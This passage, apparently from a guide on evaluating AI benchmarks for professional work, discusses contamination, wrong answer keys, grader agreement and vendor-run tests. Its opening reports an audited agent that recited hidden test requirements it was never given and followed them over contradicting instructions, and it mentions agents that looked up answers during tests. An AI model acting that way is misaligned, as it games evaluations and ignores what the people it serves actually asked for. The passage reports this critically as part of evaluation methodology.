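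The paper also cites recent audits of an agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had never been given. Its predecessor never did this. When the auditors changed the task to contradict the hidden requirements, the agent still followed those requirements. In professional work, such an agent might apply a remembered version of a task and ignore what the client asked for.

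The paper recalculates the score with every leaked question marked wrong, to show how much of it depends on leaked questions. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 questions right, including 30 that had leaked. Its score falls from 90% to 75%. But the model might have answered many of those 30 correctly without having seen them, so the adjusted score is better for exposing leakage than for estimating what the model can do. Dropping the 30 questions from the test instead would leave 150 right out of 170, or 88%.

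*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping test questions private removes only one source of inflated scores, because agents can also find answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found solutions in blog posts and coding agents that looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

### A benchmark with mostly private tasks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 experts helped develop the tasks from projects they had already completed. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and in most cases a program checks the resulting file against a hidden reference. In one legal task, the agent must work out the fees due under a jurisdiction's rules from a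 register of billed work. About 90% of the tasks are private, and the organisers plan to use them to replace the public tasks periodically.

The best agent in Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Even on the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that most resemble Terminal-Bench, it completed only 23.3%. A buyer who took the 82% as a guide to professional computer work in general would have greatly overestimated the agent.

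Results have since improved. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of tasks fully completed. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow with 43.4% each, three tasks fewer. Carbon scores 77.4% with partial credit, so it partly completed many of the tasks it failed. The 122 tasks in this version differ from the earlier set, which may account for some of the rise from 24.0%.

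These results also come from the public tasks, so the private pool does not directly protect them from leaks. Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, helps fund the benchmark.

### Whether the answer key is right

Sometimes a model fails a task because the benchmark is wrong. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues later left those tasks out. Princeton's page on the cleaned benchmark lists answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and tasks that were impossible because they referred to dates in the past.

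Kirgis and colleagues checked the same 50 tasks before they knew of the earlier review and found errors in 25. They then recalculated how often 13 agents succeeded on all five attempts at a task. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

On 50 tasks, 20.8% is about ten tasks, and 40.0% of 25 tasks is also ten. The agents had almost never passed the flawed tasks five times out of five, so hardly any agent could have scored much above 50% on the original test. However, the researchers began by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, which is a good way to find errors that penalise correct work but could easily miss errors that let bad work pass.

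Faulty benchmark tasks can make scores too low or too high. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired faulty tasks, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5.0% to 69.2%. On another, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the broken version had accepted outputs that the repaired one rejects.

Small errors in a scoring program can have large effects. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to a benchmark of office work, describes ten tasks in which the agent had to email a given text. The instructions showed line breaks as a code, but the answer key contained actual line breaks, so an agent that copied the text exactly as shown failed all ten.

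Correcting a benchmark's tasks can leave the rules behind them unclear. Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, has adopted many corrections from outside users. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 29 changed airline tasks in the new version but finds that the airline's policy still contains ambiguous rules. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with a workaround allowed in one and refused in the other. New instructions to the simulated customers settle those two cases, but the clause is still unclear.

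Wrong answer keys also distort some measures of reliability more than others. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full and cleaned versions of τ-bench, accuracy was higher on the cleaned version, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when a wrong key marks its correct answer as a failure. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent tends to fail every run of a task with a wrong key, which still counts as consistent.

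### Whether the average applies to the case at hand

A model with a good average score can still do poorly in some fields. On XpertBench, GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 42.84% in science and engineering. Sun, Han and colleagues found a similar spread in Agents' Last Exam, where two leading models scored roughly 55% to 85% in their best fields, 50% to 55% in business and law, and under 25% in education. That benchmark's current version has only two legal tasks, so an agent could fail both and still rank first overall.

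Even an average score on legal questions alone may cover very different kinds of work. PRBench's questions span 114 countries and 47 US jurisdictions, and about half of the legal questions represent non-expert users. A firm that handles only English supply agreements would learn more from a small set of questions about such agreements than from the overall score.

Users may also be more difficult in practice than in the test. In 13 of τ-bench's valid airline tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, although the two models succeeded on all five attempts about equally often. An airline with many insistent customers would have had good reason to prefer Gemini, but the main score did not show this.

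Scores also vary between runs of the same task. Fennelly and colleagues ran every APEX prompt three times, and the best and worst scores differed by 11.9 percentage points on average. They based their published results on the median run, but a lawyer who uses the model once may get a better or worse response than the median.

### Whether the benchmark tested the system in use

LegalBench tests models, but the firm is buying a product. The software around a model can change its results considerably, and the model developer's own software may not be the best choice. In the first results from Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a coding tool from another company. GPT-5.4 varied more, completing 7.2% in OpenAI's Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

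Sun, Han and colleagues estimate that, among well-built agents, the choice of model accounts for about three times as much of the spread in results as the choice of software. A buyer can therefore still learn something from a model's score.

Scale AI reports that web search improved some models' answers on PRBench but made others' worse, because those models relied too much on what they found. If the contract assistant searches a legal database before it answers, a score measured without search could overstate or understate its performance. The Open Agent Leaderboard tries to deal with this by testing complete agents and reporting their cost, but such a list will rarely include a firm's own product set up the way the firm would use it.

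### What public benchmarks do well

Outsiders found the errors in τ-bench because they could read its tasks and rerun them. The 200 tasks in the first version of APEX are private, so if a similar share of them were faulty, no outsider could tell. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a later benchmark in the series, has 480 tasks created by bankers, consultants and lawyers, and its organisers published the dataset. Other researchers can now check the tasks, but publishing them also makes it more likely that models will train on them.

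Rerunning a benchmark is useful only if the rerun follows the original procedure closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its model rankings with those from HELM, an established set of benchmark results. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four others it was only 0.25, probably because the two groups prompted the models differently and got answers in different formats. The comparison covered only three models, so the figures are rough.

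Buyers can also read published benchmark results for free, but running the benchmarks is becoming expensive. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of testing leading models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, and reports that one leaderboard of nine models and nine benchmarks cost $40,000 to run once. Expert labour costs even more. At 3.5 hours per task, professionals would need about 700 hours to produce one set of answers to APEX's 200 tasks.

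The best argument for public scores is that they tend to agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together, and should track scores for other abilities less closely. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. The capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models alike, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. The capability benchmarks seem to measure a general ability, so a high score on one is some evidence of competence on other tasks.

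This agreement has limits that matter for professional work. In part of the study, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring method had about twice the effect of a shared subject on how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with AI graders formed their own group. PRBench, APEX and XpertBench all use AI graders, so their rankings may differ from LegalBench's partly because of the grading.

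The 53 models also ranged from very small to very large. It is easy for two tests to agree that a large model beats a tiny one, but a law firm usually chooses among the leaders. Of the top 37 models on LegalBench, 17 also appear, in what seems to be the same version, on Scale AI's PRBench list. The rank correlation between their two sets of scores is only about 0.16. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6, and the two companies did not always use the same settings. Six of the 17 show how much the order changes:

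| Model | LegalBench (Vals AI) | PRBench (Scale AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% | 52.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% | 58.81 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 49.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.03% | 40.60 |
| GPT-5 | 86.02% | 48.96 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 84.98% | 57.05 |

Consistency on easy questions does not predict how models rank on PRBench either. GPT-6.2 Astra was far more dependable than Claude Opus 5.5 in *Humanity's First Exam*, but it scores 43.08 on PRBench, compared with 55.33 for Opus 5.5. A firm could reasonably use LegalBench to exclude a model that scores 60%, but to choose between Fable 5.1 and Argon for drafting advice, it would do better to test both on a dozen of its own questions.

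## Expert panels as judges of AI work

A firm that tests two models on a dozen of its own questions needs someone to judge the answers. It can't use an answer key to decide whether a memo gives good advice, so the natural judges are people who write such memos for a living. In 2025, OpenAI used a panel of professionals like these in its GDPval evaluation and found that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work.

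### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and nurses, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The occupations chosen were those with the highest total wages in each sector, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital.

OpenAI then recruited people from those occupations. It required at least four years of experience, and the experts it chose averaged 14 years. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of them got to contribute tasks.

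Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task, consisting of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The deliverable is the human answer in the later comparison. The experts wrote 1,320 tasks, which take a professional an average of about seven hours each, and OpenAI published 220 of them. The expert who supplied the human answer had also written the request and so knew exactly what it meant, whereas a model had only the text and files.

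The review process reduced that advantage. An OpenAI model screened each task for problems such as missing files. A generalist then checked it against the project's rules, and a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Graders later rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Requests at work are often vaguer, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

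OpenAI brought in additional experts to grade the work. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not alter the work, so its style could still reveal which model had written it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have acted on such clues. Asking graders to guess the author after each ranking would have shown how well the blinding worked.

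Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model this way takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

### From human graders to AI graders

In the first results, from September 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest rate of any model. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of comparisons when the deliverable was a slide deck and 14% when it was plain text. A firm that wants plain-text advice would have learned little from Claude's overall rate.

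These figures are now out of date. By December 2025 the rate had reached 70.9% for GPT-5.2, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025). The research organisation Epoch AI points out that the public leaderboard gives both wins alone and wins plus ties, so anyone who quotes such a figure should say whether it includes ties. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's benchmark results.

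Current results come mainly from a version that does without human graders. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models do GDPval tasks with a command line and a web browser. An AI grader then compares unlabelled work from two models and picks the better piece. The benchmarking firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess, and fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

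1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Opus should win about 82% of comparisons with the fixed model, which it leads by 266 points, and about 51% of comparisons with Muse, which it leads by nine. The top six models are within 36 points of each other, and each rating has a margin of error of 22 to 27 points, so their order could easily change.

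These ratings compare models only with each other, so nobody can convert 1866 into a win rate over professionals or compare it with the 70.9% from 2025. They also depend on how the AI grader judges quality. OpenAI built its own AI grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, but still recommends human experts for grading. Its grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that involved audio or needed internet access. It also agreed less with human experts when it graded work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favour their own output.

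### How much graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two human experts and 65.7% between the AI grader and a human expert.

Raw agreement like this is hard to interpret because graders sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two lawyers each read the same 100 memos from the contract assistant, and each approves 90. If each had picked the ten rejects at random, they would still agree on about 82 memos: 81 that both approve and one that both reject. If they actually agree on 85, they have barely beaten chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

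κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two lawyers, κ is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report kappa, because it fits poorly with verdicts that have an order, from loss through tie to win. Its correction for chance still gives a rough estimate. If two graders have the same overall tendencies, chance alone produces at least 50% agreement under OpenAI's scoring, so the corrected figure for the human experts cannot be higher than about 0.42. With chance at 50%, the AI grader's figure is about 0.31, and the gap of five percentage points between the AI grader and the experts is a quarter of the agreement that the experts reached beyond chance.

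Experts agree far more often on narrow questions, such as whether a memo mentions a risk, than on whether the memo is good. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria for each. One criterion was whether a memo mentions that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a fund's rating. When two more specialists checked 1,127 judgements of whether a response met a criterion, agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. But someone first has to decide which criteria to include, and reviewers sent back 41% of the specialists' criteria for improvement.

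AI graders were less accurate than the specialists on the same criteria. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2% on a measure of agreement with the specialists minus a penalty for bias. If a grader scores one model three points too high and another one point too low, the penalty is four points. Longer reasoning generally improved a grader's agreement with the specialists but also increased its bias. On PRBench's criteria, by contrast, the AI grader agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, so a buyer needs to see how well each grader agrees with experts on each benchmark.

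### When experts hold different standards

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the pieces of work, rather than from differences between graders or random error. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. They had a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores reflected differences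 between the replies.

Averaging over several graders helps if their errors are independent. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders when a single grader has reliability r:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.269 and three graders, this is 0.807 / 1.538, or about 0.52, which matches what Jafari and colleagues found. Solving for k shows how many psychiatrists it would take to reach 0.8:

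k = 0.8(1 − r) / 0.2r ≈ 10.9, so 11.

Some qualities would need many more:

| Quality rated | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
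| All eight, pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |

Hiring 42 psychiatrists would not resolve the disagreement over boundaries, however. One psychiatrist, called Rater C in the paper, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Both explained their criteria clearly in interviews. Rater C gave a high mark only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

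The average of 4 and 2 is 3, a score that fits neither rule. A larger panel would make the average more reliable, since a second panel recruited in the same way would probably arrive at a similar figure. But the average would be no more valid, because it would still depend on how many psychiatrists of each kind the researchers happened to recruit.

The psychiatrists' scores also tended to be further apart on replies about suicide and hallucinations, where a mistake could do the most harm, than on replies about attention disorders. With only three raters, the study cannot show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, but it shows that qualified people can apply incompatible standards even after training on the same rubric.

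A law firm has an advantage over a researcher because it can choose a standard. If one partner would fail any memo that omits the governing law and another would pass it, the firm can settle the rule before anyone grades. If it can't, it should report the two partners' results separately, because an average score would hide the disagreement from whoever decides how to use the assistant.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

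GDPval's graders compared pieces of work, while the psychiatrists scored each reply on its own. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same legal work. Its 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and included finding the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

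The researchers tested pairwise comparison and rubric scoring on answers whose intended order they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) by asking for more or less of qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. They then measured how well each method recovered that order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. Across the 30 tasks, the correlation averaged 0.908 for pairwise comparison and 0.150 for rubrics, so the order from rubrics was not much better than a random one. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score.

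The 0.908 describes the combined verdict of many lawyers. A single comparison favoured the better level 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubrics and 50% for chance. Each task received about 17 verdicts on each pair of levels. If each verdict is independently right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A firm with one partner grading should expect accuracy much closer to 67%. Pooling did not make the rubrics reliable, because the average of many rubric scores still reflects only what the rubric measures. Answers from different levels got the same number of points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time.

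The study's main weakness is that the quality levels came from prompts. An answer counted as "excellent" because the researchers had asked Claude for an excellent answer. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences between levels were realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, but nobody independently established that each answer was better than those at lower levels. The researchers also told Claude to raise or lower all of an answer's qualities together, whereas real memos are more mixed and can be thorough but unclear.

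The answer requested at the higher quality level was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a grader who always picked the longer text would have scored almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker answers until they were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

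If length had helped the excellent answers before as much as it hurt them afterwards, each effect would be half of the 26.7-point fall, or about 13.3 points. Length would then account for about 66% of their original 20.3-point advantage over a coin toss. This need not be bias, since a longer memo may cover more risks, and rewriting an answer to a target length can also change its quality. But much less of the advantage now clearly comes from lawyers recognising better legal work.

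The results therefore support comparison as a quick way to rank two models on similar tasks, if the answers are similar in length. A rubric written to detect these particular differences might have done better, so the results do not show that rubrics in general are useless. A rubric also records why an answer lost marks, which a firm needs to know to decide what its lawyers should check.

Eight AI graders from several companies also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using rubrics, but they did not always agree with the lawyers. The correlation between GPT-5.4's order and the lawyers' was 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the correlations were 0.611 and 0.242, so a more powerful model is not necessarily a better substitute for a human panel.

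### When the experts' answer is wrong

Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that they are right, since they can agree on a wrong answer or write one into the answer key. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers to numbers so that a program could check them without relying on a grader's judgment.

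OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. Its initial score was lower because several more of its answers differed from the key. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in each case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. They also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and changed the key to accept the alternatives they had seen.

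As a model improves, a larger share of its disagreements with the experts' answer key come from mistakes in the key. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems, the key is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. The model will be right and the key wrong on 4.9% of problems (0.98 × 0.05), while the model will be wrong and the key right on 1.9% (0.02 × 0.95). About 70% of the disagreements would be the experts' mistakes. An evaluator who counted every disagreement against the model would report an accuracy of about 93%.

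Checking only the problems where the model and the answer key disagree misses any errors they share. Shared errors are possible in TheoPhysEval because some specialists used AI tools to help solve their problems. Astra's result of 49 out of 50 also comes from a single run, so it measures accuracy but not consistency.

Lawyers who disagree about a memo often have no check comparable to redoing a calculation, which lets physicists settle a dispute over a number. A grader may also mark an unfamiliar argument as a mistake. The firm should therefore ask a second lawyer to review every answer that the first lawyer failed, along with a sample of those that passed, without showing the first verdict.

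### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can be correct in every line and still fail to catch a dangerous answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one error into each of another model's answers to medical questions, leaving the rest unchanged. They used 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, fabricated studies and missed contraindications. An AI grader then scored both the original and altered versions of each answer with the benchmark's rubric.

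On all three medical benchmarks the researchers tested, the most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer that gave a hundred times the safe dose scored the same as the original. The researchers summarise the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect rubric would score 1, and a rubric that did not distinguish between the answers would score 0.5. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, scored 0.599, the best of the three.

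Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers, two reviewers to each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers, but chance alone would produce about 68% agreement if each reviewer said yes 80.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore close to zero, which means the reviewers had little consensus about which errors mattered.

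Much of the disagreement came from four kinds of error, such as overconfidence, that do not directly change a treatment. Excluding these errors raised agreement to 84%. The clinicians agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds mattered, but the rubrics were among the worst at detecting them.

A rubric can miss factual errors because someone writes it before seeing the answer. A doctor can anticipate that a bad answer will tell a patient with chest pain to wait, and can write a criterion for that, but nobody can list every wrong dose of every drug that an answer might mention. Similarly, a rubric for a contract review memo may require it to identify the customer's right to terminate, but is unlikely to include a criterion for a notice period that the model made up.

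Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a criterion for each kind of error helped the grader catch some kinds. It then caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. In a second experiment, a program split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. Among pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it isolated the inserted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and flagged 87.5% of those errors, catching about 78% overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, though some of these may have been real mistakes because no one had verified the originals.

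The inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own, so these rates will not carry over exactly to ordinary use. The blind spot is still a good reason to check facts separately from the rubric. Artificial Analysis now does this in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, where work that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A law firm can do this more easily than a hospital because it can check every quotation and date against the contract.

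### What a win rate over professionals measures

A win rate measures the average quality of a model's work relative to other work. Like accuracy, it can be the same for a model that always loses on the same tasks and one that loses on different tasks each time. GDPval could distinguish these models because each model attempts every task three times, but its headline figure pools all nine verdicts on a task.

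The win rate also leaves out how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If it lost the other 61% and none of its winning work was catastrophic, roughly 2% of all its work was, but the experts did not check the wins. They also did not rate the professionals' work this way, so the study doesn't show whether people make such mistakes less often.

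Disagreement between graders also distorts the figure. Suppose each expert independently picks the worse piece 18% of the time, which would produce about the 71% agreement that OpenAI found. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would win 18%. The real effect depends on how close the two pieces are. GPT-4o won 12.5%, less than that 18%, so experts evidently make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious. But among close competitors, grading errors pull win rates towards 50% and make the models look more alike than they are.

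A panel may prefer one piece of work to another even when neither is good enough. Epoch AI recently tested whether six models could do tasks from its own staff's work to the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them could, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. Besides asking its own panel which memo is better, a firm can ask each lawyer whether they would send the memo to the client and what would happen if someone did.

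The time spent reviewing AI work limits how much time a firm saves. In GDPval, professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, but an expert took 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert also redoes the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 falls short, each task takes about 360 minutes on average, and the firm works only 1.12 times faster. Even a model that won every comparison would make the firm only about 3.6 times faster if each review still took 109 minutes. To save more time, the firm has to know which work it can safely check less, and it can't learn that from a win rate.

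## Tests run or paid for by vendors, and independent audits

Few firms can pay a panel of lawyers to grade hundreds of memos, so most rely on tests that somebody else ran. The tester is often a vendor, meaning a company that sells the tested product, a rival product, or a service that people need more if the product does badly. A vendor's test can be accurate, but the vendor has a reason to pick favourable tasks and keep unfavourable results private, so a buyer needs to know who chose the tasks and who decided which results to publish.

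### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a vendor runs its own test and controls everything about it. In a commissioned test, the vendor pays an outside laboratory to run the test. They agree on the tasks, and their contract may let the vendor keep the report private.

Other testers choose their own tasks and may take no money from vendors, but they need vendors to give them access to the product. A vendor can refuse to take part, though it cannot forbid publication. Vendors have withdrawn from Vals AI's legal studies, and Fortune (2025) reports that critics faulted a comparison of legal research tools for leaving out Harvey, Legora and other widely used products.

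In an independent audit, the auditor examines the product against stated criteria and gains nothing from either a good or a bad result.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tasks | Who pays | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own test | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Commissioned test | The tester and the vendor, by agreement | The vendor | Often the vendor, depending on the contract |
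| Test that depends on vendors for access | The tester | The tester or its funders | No vendor directly, but any vendor can refuse access |
| Independent audit | The auditor, following stated criteria | A buyer, a public body, or the vendor for a fee fixed in advance | Nobody |

A vendor can pay for an independent audit, just as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. The audit loses its independence if the vendor can also choose the tasks, block the report or withhold the fee.

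Testers should state who made each decision. *Measuring Correct Work* (2026), the testing firm Signal65's account of its method, makes clear that the firm decides which parts of a job to simulate and score. A buyer should look for equally plain statements about payment and publication.

### The Pearl leaderboard

In May 2026, Pearl announced that leading AI models fall short of expert judgment "nearly 30% of the time". Its press release, *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026), describes a test of 25 models on about 510 questions in business, health, law, pets and technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest "expert alignment", at 72.7%. GPT-5 scored 72.5%, GPT-5.1 72.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 71.9%.

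Experts with professional credentials wrote the reference answers, but an AI model graded the responses. According to Newsweek's *Top AI Models Might Be Confident*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet compared each response with the expert's answer and scored it from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, prioritisation and professional judgment. However, John Koetsier wrote in *Top Frontier AI Models Top Out At C+*, a summary of his Forbes article, that licensed professionals had judged the results.

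#### From a five-point scale to a percentage

Pearl did not explain in the press release how it turned scores from 1 to 5 into a percentage. There are at least three plausible ways:

- Divide the average score by 5. GPT-5.5's 72.7% would then mean an average of 3.64, and a model with the lowest mark on every question would still get 20%.
- Stretch the scale so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%. GPT-5.5's average would then be 3.91.
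- Count the answers that score at least 4. GPT-5.5 would then have reached that level on 72.7% of questions.

Only the third method would justify the words "nearly 30% of the time". The other two produce an average, which doesn't show how often a model fails. Suppose one model scores 4 on each of 100 legal questions, while another scores 5 on 75 of them and 1 on the other 25. Both average 4, but if a lawyer considers a 4 good enough to use, the first model never fails and the second fails a quarter of the time.

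Pearl reports that some widely used models scored about 20% in fields such as law and health. It seems unlikely that Pearl calculated these scores by dividing the average mark by 5, because those models would then have received the lowest possible mark on nearly every question. Newsweek describes alignment as something other than a simple right-or-wrong score, which suggests an average rescaled to run from 0% to 100% more than a count. A buyer could find out which method Pearl used by asking how many answers received each of the five marks.

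#### How much the ranking means

Even if the percentage is a share of correct answers, 510 questions leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% margin of error for GPT-5.5 is

1.96 × √(0.727 × 0.273 / 510) ≈ 0.039,

or about four percentage points. The top four models are within 0.8 points of each other. All the models answered the same questions, which can narrow the margin on the difference between two of them. But even if two models' results had a correlation of 0.9, the margin would be about 1.7 points, so the test cannot show which of the four is best.

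Pearl also found that having models reason for longer raised their scores by only 1 to 2.6 points, and concluded that the gain might not justify the cost. That may be true, but with so few questions it is hard to tell a one-point gain from no gain, or from a gain of two or three points.

The differences between fields are larger. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in business, 68.8% in health and 62.1% in pets. If Pearl divided the questions evenly, each field had about 102, and the margin of error on the difference between two fields is about 12 points. The 18.8-point gap between business and pets is probably not due to chance, but it might reflect harder pet questions or more demanding answers from the pet experts.

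Pearl's claim that leading models have converged "below expert level" lacks a human baseline. A score of 100% would mean matching the expert who wrote the reference answer, but another qualified lawyer might well leave out a point that the first one included. Pearl could have had a second group of experts answer the questions and had Claude grade their answers the same way. If those experts had averaged 75%, the models' scores would look close to expert level.

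#### Pearl's interest in the result

Pearl sells human verification of AI answers and offers customers access to more than 12,000 experts. It belongs to the same group as JustAnswer, a service that connects people with professionals. The finding that AI alone falls short of experts is also the main argument for buying Pearl's product.

In February 2026, Pearl's *Independent AI Benchmarking for Professional Services* argued for private tests like Pearl's own and ended with a sales pitch. Pearl is independent of the model developers, but its business depends on its test results. The article listed seven fields, two of which, automotive and general consumer questions, are missing from the May announcement. Every model had done poorly on general consumer questions, so leaving them out probably raised the scores, which goes against Pearl's interest. Another vendor could drop a field to serve its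 own interest, so any such change needs an explanation.

### Descrybe's perfect score

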